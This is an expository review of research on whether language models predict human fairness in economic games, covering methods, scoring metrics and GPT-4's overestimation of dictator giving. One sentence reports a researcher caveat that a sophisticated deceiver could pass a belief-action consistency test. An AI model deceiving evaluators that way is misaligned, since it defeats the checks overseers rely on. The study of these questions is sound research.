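# How language models predict other agents' fairness in economic games

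## The games, and what people do in them

An economic game is an experiment in which people make choices about real money under fixed rules. Economists use these games to measure how people share, trust and cooperate. They usually have two strangers play once, without either learning who the other is. Players in these one-shot anonymous games can't build a reputation or take revenge later, so nothing outside the players enforces fairness, but they still share a good deal.

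Language models increasingly advise people or make decisions for them, often when someone else's reaction matters. Economic games can test whether a model predicts that reaction correctly, because experimenters have recorded how people play them for more than forty years.

The textbook benchmark assumes that players care only about their own earnings, know that the others do too, and calculate without error. A best response is the move that earns a player the most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves in which every player's move is a best response to the others', so no player can earn more by changing only their own move.

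### Dividing a sum of money

In the dictator game, only one player makes a decision. The dictator receives, say, $10 and chooses how much to give to a second player, who must accept it. A dictator who gives $3 keeps $7. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled 616 experiments and found that dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average.

Few people give the average 28%. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected 94 versions of the standard game with a similar mean, 30.6%. In the 41 studies that reported the full spread of choices, 34.7% of dictators kept everything, 25.9% gave exactly half and 8.5% gave it all away. The average also varies with the sample and the rules. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran the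 game with 7,236 adults in representative samples from six rich countries. They gave 43% on average, and only 9% kept everything, but they had just played two other games about trust and cooperation, which may have raised their giving. Giving falls when the dictator may also take money from the other player. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and disagreed with it on only one important point, this "take" option.

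In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of the $10, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the proposer offers $4 and the responder accepts, they earn $6 and $4; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept a single cent, because a cent is better than nothing, and a selfish proposer who knows this would offer a cent. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, because it starts from the game's last move and works back. The game has many other Nash equilibria. For example, if a responder were certain to reject anything under $5, the proposer's best response would be to offer $5. Backward induction rules out such cases because a selfish responder would not carry out the threat to reject low offers.

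Real responders do reject offers. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% on average and responders turned down 16.2% of offers. In the first experiment, in 1982, one responder refused 1.20 German marks out of 4. A responder's acceptance threshold is the smallest share they will take, and some experimenters ask for it before the responder sees any offer. Half is the most common offer, according to the meta-analyses summarised in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026). Average offers vary from place to place, from 26% among Machiguenga men in the Peruvian Amazon to 51% in a small Japanese sample. Larger stakes change offers little. The share offered fell by less than six percentage points across the range of sums that Oosterbeek and colleagues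 covered.

### Trust and cooperation

The trust game adds the possibility of making money together. In the original design, an investor and a trustee each start with $10. The investor sends any part of their $10, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Suppose the investor sends $5. The trustee receives $15 and returns $7, so the investor ends with $12 and the trustee with $18. A selfish trustee would return nothing, and an investor who foresaw that would send nothing. Both would then end with their original $10, missing a joint gain of up to $20.

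*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Investors sent about 50% of their money on average, and trustees returned about 37% of what they had available. When the investment is tripled, the trustee has to return a third of the tripled amount for the investor to break even. At 37%, an investment of $5 brings back $5.55. This profit is so small that an investor who slightly overestimates what the trustee will return can lose money. These averages are also mostly Western. Lin and Gelfand point out in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?* that over 68% of the studies in a meta-analysis of trust games drew on North America or Europe, which hold 17% of the world's population.

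In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. One of the games in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used the payoffs below. The first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10.8, 10.8 | 4.6, 12 |
| **Defect** | 12, 4.6 | 4.8, 4.8 |

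When both players choose at the same time, defecting earns a player more whether the other cooperates (12 instead of 10.8) or defects (4.8 instead of 4.6). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would earn more than twice as much if both cooperated. In an experiment with 62 students at Nottingham, the cooperation rate in this game was 65%.

Cooperating is unusually easy in this game, because a player gains only 1.2 by defecting against a cooperator. Gächter and colleagues found that cooperation drops as this temptation grows. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, had instead concluded from 96 earlier studies that the best predictor of cooperation in one-shot games was risk, meaning the loss to a cooperator who meets a defector. When Gächter and colleagues reanalysed those data using only games in which mutual cooperation gives the largest joint earnings,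 the effect of risk was no longer statistically significant. This dispute makes it hard to name a single human baseline for the prisoner's dilemma, so anyone predicting cooperation has to look at the payoffs first.

The sequential prisoner's dilemma keeps the same payoffs but lets the second mover see the first mover's choice. A selfish second mover defects in either case, so a selfish first mover who expects this defects too, and each earns 4.8. Many people, however, are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if the other player does and defect if not. A first mover who cooperates with such a person earns 10.8.

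### The guessing game

The guessing game, also called the beauty contest, measures how carefully players expect others to think, and has little to do with fairness. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If three players pick 20, 40 and 60, the average is 40, two-thirds of that is about 27, and the player who picked 20 wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random, with an average of 50, should choose 33. Someone who expects everyone else to have worked that out should choose 22, and so on down to 0, the only Nash equilibrium. Most people stop after one or two steps of this reasoning, so a player who chooses 0 usually loses.

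### Why expectations matter separately from preferences

A player may be generous because they like giving or because of what they expect the other player to do. Economists call a concern for others' payoffs, or for equality, a social preference. As Capraro and colleagues note, a dictator's choice depends on preferences alone, because the recipient can do nothing to change the outcome. The choices of proposers, investors and first movers can also depend on how they expect the other player to respond.

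Suppose a proposer has $10 to divide and cares only about money. In this invented example, she thinks a responder has a 30% chance of accepting $1, a 70% chance of accepting $3, and is certain to accept $5. Offering $1 earns her $2.70 on average, offering $3 earns $4.90, and offering $5 earns $5, so she splits the money evenly out of pure self-interest. If she thought the responder would settle for less, she would offer less. Oosterbeek and colleagues report the common interpretation that real proposers are motivated by both a taste for fairness and a fear of rejection. An observer cannot tell from an offer alone how much each motive contributed.

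The first mover in a sequential prisoner's dilemma can make a similar calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the second mover answers cooperation with cooperation, and assume that the second mover always answers defection with defection. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating earns 10.8*p* + 4.6(1 − *p*) on average and defecting earns 4.8. Cooperating earns more when *p* exceeds 0.2/6.2, or about 3%, so even a selfish first mover should cooperate if there is a small chance above that threshold that the second mover will reciprocate. In the simultaneous version, a selfish player should defect because defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

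Beliefs still matter in the simultaneous game to players who are not selfish. A conditional cooperator wants to cooperate with other cooperators, but has to guess whether the opponent is one. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), a discussion paper from the University of Nottingham, reports that temptation deters cooperation both directly and by lowering players' beliefs about how cooperative their opponent will be. To separate these effects, experimenters have to ask about beliefs as well as record moves. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, had every subject choose as first mover, choose as second mover for each possible first move, and state what they thought other second movers would do.

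Researchers disagree about how much of an investor's trust comes from expecting money back. *Cultures of Kindness*, an early version of Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, describes experiments by Ashraf and colleagues in which the expected return mattered more to investors than kindness did. Kovacs and colleagues found the reverse in much larger samples. Giving in the dictator game accounted for 12.5% of the variation in the amounts people sent, and the expected return for only 6.6%. About 29% of investors' decisions did not fit an attempt to earn the most money, and in another 27% investors sent money while apparently expecting only to break even. The study measured expectations with a single question and did not pay people for accuracy, so it probably understates the role of expectations somewhat. Either way, a large transfer is weak evidence that the investor expected a large return.

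### Why people expect fairness from strangers

A selfish player has no reason to be fair in a one-shot anonymous game, but most players seem to know that most strangers are not selfish in this sense. Social norms, which are shared ideas of what is appropriate in a situation, are part of the explanation. In the dictator game the norm is an even split, and people who fall short of a norm feel guilt or embarrassment even when nobody can identify them. Players who feel this themselves can guess that others do. Many people are also conditional cooperators, meaning that they cooperate more when others do, and a player who expects this has a reason to cooperate first. Kovacs and colleagues measured conditional cooperation with a game in which four people contribute to a common pot. They found that 82% of participants contributed more when the others did, a figure that includes people whose contributions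 rose only slightly. Players' expectations can also be quite accurate. Investors in the same study expected a transfer of 5 units to bring back about 9 on average. Trustees, who could also draw on their own starting money, returned 37% of the 25 units they then held, or a little over 9.

Economists often write the pull of a norm as a cost. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, present a simple version from earlier work, in which a player who falls short of the norm gets

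*u* = *x* − *γ*(*c* − *c\**)²

Here *x* is the money the player keeps, *c* is what the player contributes, *c\** is the norm, and *γ* measures how much the player minds breaking it. For a dictator with $10 and a norm of $5, the best gift is 5 − 1/(2*γ*) dollars. Someone with a *γ* of 0.25 gives $3, and anyone with a *γ* of 0.1 or less gives nothing. The formula captures why people compromise between greed and fairness, but because it is so smooth, it never produces a gift of exactly half, which about a quarter of dictators choose.

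People's beliefs about what others should do are also a poor substitute for their beliefs about what others will do. Bicchieri and Xiao, in an experiment described by Johnson and Mislin, told some dictators how others had behaved and other dictators how people believed one should behave. When the two conflicted, players tended to do what others had done.

### Three tasks for a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of human writing, which includes plenty of material on fairness, from published experiments to novels and advice columns. Developers then usually apply preference training, in which people or automated systems rate the model's answers and further training makes well-rated answers more likely. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is meant to produce a helpful and safe assistant, and accurate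 forecasts of strangers are at most a by-product. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain-of-thought, before they answer. To make room for this reasoning, Araujo and Uhlig allowed a DeepSeek model 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, ten times the limit they set for the other models.

Researchers put such models into economic games in three ways that are easy to confuse.

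A model can play as itself. Araujo and Uhlig told models that they had a sum to divide with a person or another AI, and asked what they proposed. One can try to infer an implied belief from the offer, meaning the expectation about the other player that would make the offer sensible, but sometimes no expectation would. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, playing for itself with $10 against another AI, offered about nine-tenths of the money. No belief about the responder could justify that for a proposer who wanted to earn much, since a far smaller offer would be safe. When the same model advised a person facing an AI responder, it recommended offering about a fifth.

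A model can also play as a simulated person. The researcher describes a participant, perhaps by age, gender and personality, and the model chooses a move as that participant. The moves from many runs together form a prediction of what a human group would do.

Researchers can also ask a model to forecast what people will do. Capraro and colleagues gave chatbots the instructions of real dictator games, asked them to imagine 1,000 people in a named country facing the same decision, and had them estimate how many would choose each option. These estimates are stated beliefs, which researchers can compare directly with what people chose.

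Success at playing a game does not guarantee success at predicting how people will play it, or the reverse. A model could split every sum evenly in its own play and still correctly forecast that about a third of dictators will keep everything. Earlier research mostly found that chatbots play much as people do, and some took this as a sign that chatbots could help with human decisions. Capraro and colleagues object that an adviser has to predict what the other people involved will do, and that behaving like a person doesn't prove that a chatbot can do this.

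## How a prediction is drawn from a model and checked

Suppose a researcher wants a model's prediction of how a stranger will react to an offer of $2 out of $10 in the ultimatum game. The researcher can ask the model for a forecast, have it play the stranger, or have it play the proposer and see what it offers.

### Stated, simulated and implied predictions

The researcher can obtain a stated belief by describing the game and asking the model: "Player A has $10 and offers player B $2. If B refuses, both get nothing. How likely is B to accept, from 0 to 100%?" The researcher can then compare the answer, such as 60%, with the share of real responders who accept that offer. The researcher can also cover all offers at once by asking about a crowd: "Imagine 1,000 people playing as B. For how many is $1 the smallest acceptable offer? For how many is it $2?" Capraro and colleagues used this kind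 of prompt for the dictator game.

To simulate play, the researcher writes a prompt that gives the model a role: "You are Maria, a 34-year-old nurse. Another participant has $10 and offers you $2. If you refuse, you both get nothing. Do you accept or reject?" The researcher runs the prompt hundreds of times, usually varying the names or descriptions, and counts the acceptances. A setting called temperature controls how random the answers are. When it is near zero, the same prompt produces almost the same answer every time.

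Simulated participants date from 2022 and 2023, and the first results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) wrote a short scenario in which "Ms. Huang" receives an offer from "Mr. Wagner", and stopped the text just before her decision. They then read the probabilities that the model gave to "accept" and "reject" as the next word, rather than sampling an answer. They did this for 10,000 pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10. The largest of five early GPT models accepted and rejected offers much as people do, while the smaller ones accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate.

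Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) gave the method its economic rationale in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. Economists already reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who calculates perfectly, by giving him money, information and preferences and deducing what he will do. Horton and colleagues proposed giving the same things to a language model, which they called *Homo silicus*, and observing its choices. They recommend such simulations mainly as a cheap way to try out experiments, whose results researchers then have to confirm with people.

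An implied belief is inferred from the model's own move. Suppose a model is told, "You have $10 to divide with a stranger. If the stranger refuses your offer, you both get nothing. How much do you offer?" and it offers $3. If it is playing only for money and expects everyone to accept $5, offering $3 makes sense only if 7 × *P* is at least 5, where *P* is the probability it assigns to the stranger accepting $3. *P* must then be at least 5/7, or about 71%. This is only a lower limit, and it doesn't hold if the model made the offer for the sake of fairness.

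Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by telling the model what to aim for. When Horton and colleagues told models to care only about their own payoff, the models nearly always chose the option that paid them most. Researchers can also tell the model what to expect from other players. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, told models the other players' average contribution to a common pot and recorded how much the models contributed in response. This separates how a model responds to an expectation from what it would have expected unprompted.

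### Scoring a prediction

The simplest score is the error in the mean. If a model predicts an average gift of $4 and people give $3 on average, the error is +$1, where the plus sign means the model predicted too much generosity. Because average human giving varies between studies, an error of a few percentage points may depend on which study the researcher picks.

A correct mean can also hide a bad forecast. The invented table below gives the acceptance thresholds of ten responders, along with two forecasts.

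| Smallest acceptable offer | Ten people | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| $2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| $4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| $5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average** | **$3.00** | **$3.00** | **$3.20** |

Forecast A gets the mean exactly right. A proposer who relies on it will offer $3, expecting certain acceptance and a profit of $7. But only five of the ten people accept $3, so the offer earns $3.50 on average. Offering $5 would always earn $5, and no other whole-dollar offer earns more on average. Forecast B misses the mean by 20 cents, but a proposer who relies on it will correctly offer $5.

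Distances between distributions capture this difference. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap, across all amounts, between the real and predicted shares of people whose threshold is at or below a given amount. For forecast A, the largest gap is at $3, where the real share is 50% and the predicted share is 100%, so the distance is 0.5. For forecast B, it is 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount the predicted thresholds would have to shift to match the real ones. It is $1.40 for forecast A and $0.20 for forecast B.

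Simulated play tends to make the same mistake as forecast A. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play the common-pot game in groups of four, and compared their contributions with those of 96 people in St. Gallen. The average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the models' contributions and the people's was between 0.40 and 0.52 at every size. Copies of one model cluster around one choice, and a higher temperature only widens the cluster. People differ more because they approach the game in different ways. Pooling runs from different models and settings raised one measure of spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200.

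Correlation across conditions measures whether a model predicts more giving in the versions of a game where people do give more. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. Correlation ignores any constant error, so a forecast that is $2 too high in every version still scores 1. That error may not matter to a researcher who wants to rank versions of an experiment, but it would matter to someone deciding how much to offer a stranger.

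### Whether a model acts on what it states

A model's forecast may not match its behavior when it plays the game. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues tested this with the trust game in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), using two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 27B. They first asked each model how a trait, such as political view, affects trust. In one version of the question, they asked how much of $10 people in each group would send, assuming 100 people per group. The model then played the investor as each of 50 invented people, and the researchers compared the order of the groups in the forecast with their order in the simulated play.

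For the question about dollars, the median rank correlation was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama model and zero for the smaller one. These figures are coarse because several traits had only two or three levels, and with two levels the correlation can only be 1 or −1. The forecasts also exaggerated how much traits matter. In all three models, openness to experience explained over 50 percentage points more of the variation in transfers in the forecasts than in the simulated play.

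Mannekote and colleagues then put each model's own stated beliefs into the prompt before it played. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. When the researchers inserted slightly altered beliefs instead, none of the models followed them closely. In another test, the models forecast their own transfers over six rounds against a trustee who never returned more than a fixed sum. The errors mostly grew as the models forecast further ahead. In one sample forecast, a model wrote that the trustee always returned $1 but still planned to send $3, a certain loss of $2.

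This study mostly compares stated beliefs with simulated play, and finds that the two can give different predictions of the same behaviour. It did not ask models how much investors expect to get back, so it can't show whether a model's trust follows from its expectations about the trustee.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the link between belief and action more directly, though in medical diagnosis. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about the patient, the model's decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. For example, if the patients it diagnosed at a stated risk of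 30% turn out to be ill more often than those it cleared at the same stated risk, the model used information in its decisions that the stated probability left out.

The decisions carried extra information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though the amount was modest for the stronger models. Accounting for the decision reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with long reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions mostly shifted in a consistent direction as the stated risk rose, with one clear exception among the 16 combinations.

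This test requires no assumption about the model's preferences, the assumption that makes implied beliefs so uncertain. But passing it wouldn't prove that a model holds the belief it states, and Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass. The study also did not involve predicting another person's choice.

Studies of strategic games disagree about how closely models' actions follow their beliefs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three models play repeated two-choice games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. They asked the models what the opponent would do, and also trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to recover the opponent's strategy from the models' internal activity. In about 95% of games, a best response to the expectation recovered by the probe would have earned more than the model's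 own play. The models also made poor use of their stated beliefs. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, a Qwen model's actions agreed with its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, while an OLMo model's agreed slightly less often than chance.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found a much closer match between models' expectations and their moves. They told four newer models how many steps ahead an opponent reasons, and read the models' expectations from their chains of thought. The moves fitted these expectations at nearly every depth, even when a model had miscounted the steps. The match weakened when the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 noisy past moves. Even with clearer data, in 64 of 80 trials the models correctly identified a very sophisticated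 opponent but then chose as if they weren't thinking about the opponent at all.

The difference in prompts is one likely reason for the disagreement. In the two-choice games, Sobotka and colleagues told the models to answer with only a single letter, while Zhang and Sarkar let them reason first. A model's next move probably depends more on a belief it has just written out than on one it gives in answer to a separate question, although the two studies also used different games and models. In either case, finding out how a model will play requires observing it in the game.

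### Real and hypothetical stakes

Human subjects often behave differently when real money is at stake, so economists pay them. Johnson and Obradovich (2022), in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, tried to do the same for text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI. If the model wrote "B", the experimenter would buy a fixed number of tokens, the units in which OpenAI charges for its services. If it wrote "A", the experimenter could choose to buy anything from none to three times that number. Writing "A" therefore indicated trust. The researchers ran the game at 110 stakes between $5.30 and $16.20, with one prompt that described the purchase as real and another that described it as hypothetical.

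In the first experiment, the model trusted the human in 103 of 110 games when the prompt described the purchase as real, and in 26 of 110 when it was hypothetical. In a second experiment, the figures were 77 and 45. The size of the stake made no detectable difference. When a randomising device replaced the human, the model took the certain option in 425 of 440 runs, so its trust in the human wasn't just a preference for uncertainty or for the letter A.

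A model trying to earn as many tokens as possible would write "A" only if it expected the human to buy more than the fixed number, against his own interest. Johnson and Obradovich conclude that the model responds to incentives and behaves as if it trusts people. The control condition complicates this conclusion, because the model almost always turned down a device that picked every number with equal probability, even though the device would have yielded one and a half times the fixed number on average. Either the model was avoiding risk, in which case it must have been very optimistic about the human to trust him, or it wasn't weighing expected gains at all.

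The model had no way to verify that a purchase would take place, and the money went to OpenAI. The model's input differed between the two conditions only in wording. Between the experiments, the researchers made the wording more uniform and automated the queries, and the gap between real and hypothetical games shrank from 70 percentage points to 29. The safest conclusion is that this model trusted more when the prompt presented the situation as real. In simulated play, prompts that begin with "imagine" may therefore produce different behaviour from prompts that state the same facts outright.

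### Memorised experiments and wording

The best-known economic games appear in textbooks and thousands of papers, so a model may reproduce a published result without being able to predict a new one. Aher and colleagues thought that their models had almost certainly seen descriptions of the experiments they simulated. To guard against this, they wrote new versions of three of their four experiments, but not of the ultimatum game. The close match between simulated and human results in that game is therefore weak evidence that the model could predict responses to an unfamiliar offer.

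Changing a familiar game can reveal that a model has memorised how to play it. Zhang and Sarkar describe two studies from 2026 that used this approach. Nie and colleagues replaced well-known games with games that had randomly generated payoffs, and the models' performance dropped sharply. Georgousis and colleagues altered the payoffs of standard games, and models kept playing the usual strategy when it was no longer the right one. Such a model might also predict the usual human behaviour when the new payoffs would lead people to act differently.

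Some results hold when the question is reworded. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge, as people of various political views, whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They then translated the question into ten languages, changed the product and the occasion, and had GPT-4 write versions designed to reverse the answers. The simulated left-wingers remained more critical of the price rise than the simulated right-wingers, though in translation the simulated liberals were slightly more tolerant of it than the simulated moderates. These checks make it less likely that GPT-4 was repeating one published example, but they can't rule out that it was repeating a stereotype about left and right.

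A model won't necessarily reproduce an experiment it was trained on, either. Horton and colleagues also ran simple dictator games from a famous 2002 paper by Charness and Rabin, which was almost certainly in the models' training data. Without a persona to play, the models chose quite differently from the human subjects. Llama 3 70B tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model favoured the largest total payoff.

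Small details of a prompt can also change a prediction. In the ultimatum simulations of Aher and colleagues, men accepted an offer of $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time, although the prompts differed only in names and titles. Human experiments have also found gender differences, but not consistently. Sobotka and colleagues found that models favoured actions labelled with certain letters, whatever the payoffs. When Yamin and colleagues told models how the probabilities would be scored, Llama 4 Scout's answers changed considerably. The other models' answers varied about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the same question.

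This sensitivity lets researchers reword a prompt until it produces the human result. Aher and colleagues avoided this by adjusting their prompts only until the models reliably answered "accept" or "reject", and then looking at the outcomes. A forecast is more convincing if it also holds across several wordings chosen in advance.

### How old the tested models are

Most of this evidence comes from models that developers had replaced by late 2026. Johnson and Obradovich used a model from 2022. Mannekote and colleagues' trust-game study and Teo's comparison with human players both used models from 2024. Sobotka and colleagues drew their main results from Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, released in 2024 and 2025, and the medical study used models from 2025. Zhang and Sarkar used the newest models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, both from 2026, but developers have since released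 stronger ones.

Newer models may well act more consistently with what they state. Mannekote and colleagues expected this of models that reason at length, and the close match that Zhang and Sarkar found is consistent with that expectation. But a more consistent model doesn't necessarily predict people better. In several studies that Teo reviews, more capable models played closer to the Nash equilibrium than people do, so simulated participants may become less realistic as models improve.

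## Predicting how much people give when nothing forces them

A model that predicts too many equal splits in the ultimatum game may be overestimating either people's preference for fairness or their fear of rejection. In the dictator game the recipient can't reject anything, so a wrong prediction of how much people give suggests that the model misjudges their preferences.

A model's own gift in this game doesn't reveal what it expects of the recipient, because those expectations don't affect which gift is most profitable. Researchers can therefore learn what the model expects of people only by asking it or by having it simulate their play.

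### Testing GPT-4 on 108 experiments

Capraro and colleagues asked three chatbots from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, to predict how much dictators would give. They collected 108 sets of instructions that experimenters had given to human dictators in 12 countries. The instructions came from 38 articles, including some unpublished ones because journals may favour certain results. In 94 of the games, dictators could give any part of their money. In eight they could also take money from the recipient, and in six they could only give everything or nothing.

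In each prompt, the researchers included an experiment's instructions, translated into English where necessary, and asked for estimates of how 1,000 people in the experiment's country would choose, with a margin of error for each. They deleted each conversation afterwards so that one forecast couldn't influence the next.

GPT-4 often answered in broad categories. For a Finnish experiment in which dictators had 16 euros, it predicted that out of 1,000 people, 200 would give nothing, 400 would give 1 to 4 euros, 250 would give 5 to 9, 100 would give 10 to 15, and 50 would give everything. To compare such answers with human choices, Capraro and colleagues converted them into steps of 10% of the money. Four euros is 25% of 16, so the group giving 1 to 4 euros covered two and a half steps, and the researchers put 160 of its 400 people at 10%, 160 at 20% and 80 at 30%. They spread the group of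 250 evenly from 30% to 60%, and the group of 100 from 70% to 90%. They did the conversion themselves because when they asked GPT-4 to do it, the numbers repeatedly failed to add up to 1,000.

This conversion can hide equal splitting. GPT-4 described the group of 250 as people who give about half, but only a quarter of them fell in the 50% step. Capraro and colleagues had this problem with 11 of the 108 sets of instructions, mostly where the sum wasn't a multiple of ten. Leaving out those 11 hardly changed the results.

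Bard and Bing did much worse than GPT-4. Bard mistook one dictator game for an ultimatum game and, after the researchers corrected it, estimated that 2,000 out of 1,000 people would choose one of the options. The detailed results therefore come from GPT-4 alone.

### Too many full givers, too few equal splits

In the 94 standard games, GPT-4 predicted that people would give 42.4% of the money on average, but they gave 30.6%. The forecast was too high in 74 of the games. The table compares the forecasts with people's choices in the 41 studies that reported their full spread.

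| Dictators who give | People | GPT-4's forecast | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% | −12.4 |
| Exactly half | 25.9% | 15.7% | −10.2 |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% | +13.1 |
| Any other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% | +9.5 |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that the distribution of human giving peaks at nothing, half and everything. The textbook model of selfish players predicts only the peak at nothing.

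GPT-4 got the sizes of the peaks wrong. It overestimated generosity but predicted fewer even splits than people actually make. The even split is the fair choice in this game, as approval peaked at exactly half when Niszczota and Antoniou asked people how appropriate each possible gift was. Saying that GPT-4 overestimates fairness is therefore too loose a summary of the error.

An average can't show whether a forecaster overpredicted equality or generosity. In an invented example, ten dictators have $10 each and give $3 on average. One forecaster expects eight of them to split evenly and two to keep everything, which overpredicts equality. Another expects four to give everything and six to keep everything, which overpredicts generosity. Both predict an average gift of $4. GPT-4's error was closer to the second forecaster's. It predicted too many people giving everything, which raised its average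 gift by 13.1 percentage points, more than the whole gap of 11.8 points across the standard games. It also predicted too few equal splits, which lowered the average by 5.1 points.

The excess of full givers is better established than the shortage of equal splitters. When Capraro and colleagues compare the standard games with the games that allow taking, they put the forecast share of equal splitters in the standard games at 23.6%, not 15.7%, probably because they averaged over all 94 games instead of the 41 with full data. If so, the shortage depends partly on which games one counts.

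GPT-4 also failed to predict which experiments would produce more giving. Across the standard games listed in the study, the correlation between forecast and actual averages is about zero. GPT-4 predicted that people would give 52.5% in one Spanish experiment where they gave 12%, and 17.5% in an American one where they gave 59.6%. Some of the mismatch is noise, since many experiments were small and a single forecast can vary by chance.

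The largest errors came from an American experiment by Kuang and Bicchieri that used 16 versions of the instructions. In the seven versions labelled as social-norm conditions, people gave 27% on average, about the same as in the control version, but GPT-4 predicted 72%. Even without these seven versions, the forecasts in the table of standard games are almost 10 percentage points too high on average, and the correlation is only about 0.07.

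### Taking, boosting and stealing

When dictators can take money as well as give it, fewer people give anything and fewer split the money evenly. GPT-4 predicted both changes. In its forecasts, the share of people who give something fell from 77.4% in the standard games to 55.5% in the eight games that allowed taking, and the share who split evenly fell from 23.6% to 8.5%.

GPT-4's prediction of the average level of giving was off by 34 percentage points, nearly three times the error in the standard games. On average, people took more than they gave, so their giving was −16.7% when money taken counts as negative giving. GPT-4 predicted +17.6%.

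GPT-4 also misjudged how the effect grows in a 2007 experiment by John List, which is part of the collection. People gave 26.6% when they could only give, 6.6% when they could also take $1, and −49.6% when they could take $5. GPT-4 predicted 41.5%, 15.5% and 32%. It correctly predicted that people would give less once they could take money, but wrongly predicted that they would give more when they could take $5 than when they could take $1.

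The six all-or-nothing games had identical payoffs and differed only in the verb that described the choice, to test sensitivity to language. A generous dictator boosts the recipient in the "boost" version and declines to steal in the "steal" version. Capraro and colleagues asked GPT-4 for each forecast eight times and averaged the answers.

| Verb | People who chose generously | GPT-4's forecast |
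|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5.0% | 36.9% |
| Give | 8.5% | 32.5% |
| Donate | 11.5% | 33.8% |
| Demand | 14.5% | 37.5% |
| Take | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Steal | 29.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most generosity, but missed that "boost" would produce the least. Its forecasts put the other five verbs in the same order as the human results, although several of the differences are small. Its errors for those five were all between 22 and 26 percentage points. The forecasts could have helped a researcher choose between wordings, but they were badly wrong about how many people would be generous.

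### How robust the bias is

GPT-4 overestimated giving even in older experiments, which its training text may have included because it ended in 2021. For the 69 standard games available online before 2021, it predicted 39.9% when people gave 29.2%. If it had memorised the results, these forecasts should have been accurate. The gap was similar in the 60 games from English-speaking countries, at 42.9% against 30.7%. Capraro and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the error from the length of the instructions, the number of citations, the use of students, the dictator's initial share of the money, the year or the language.

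A more serious difficulty is that the size of GPT-4's overestimate depends on which people it is compared with. The prompt asked about people living in a country, while many of the experiments used students. The representative adult samples of Kovacs and colleagues gave 43% on average, almost exactly what GPT-4 predicted, which could mean that GPT-4 was right about the population it was asked about. But its error was only about 3 percentage points smaller in experiments without students, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4 also expected 22% of people to keep everything, while only 9% of the adults in those representative samples did.

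Of the 94 standard games, 16 come from Kuang and Bicchieri's experiment and 12 from another set of American experiments, so the games are not 94 independent tests. Turkey and India are the only countries in the collection outside Europe, the United States and Australia. All the forecasts used one style of question. Capraro and colleagues suspect that preference training is a cause, but their comparison doesn't let them test this.

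### What newer models show

These results come from a 2023 model that developers have since replaced many times. Researchers still use the dictator game, but mostly in ways that don't show whether newer models also overestimate how much people give.

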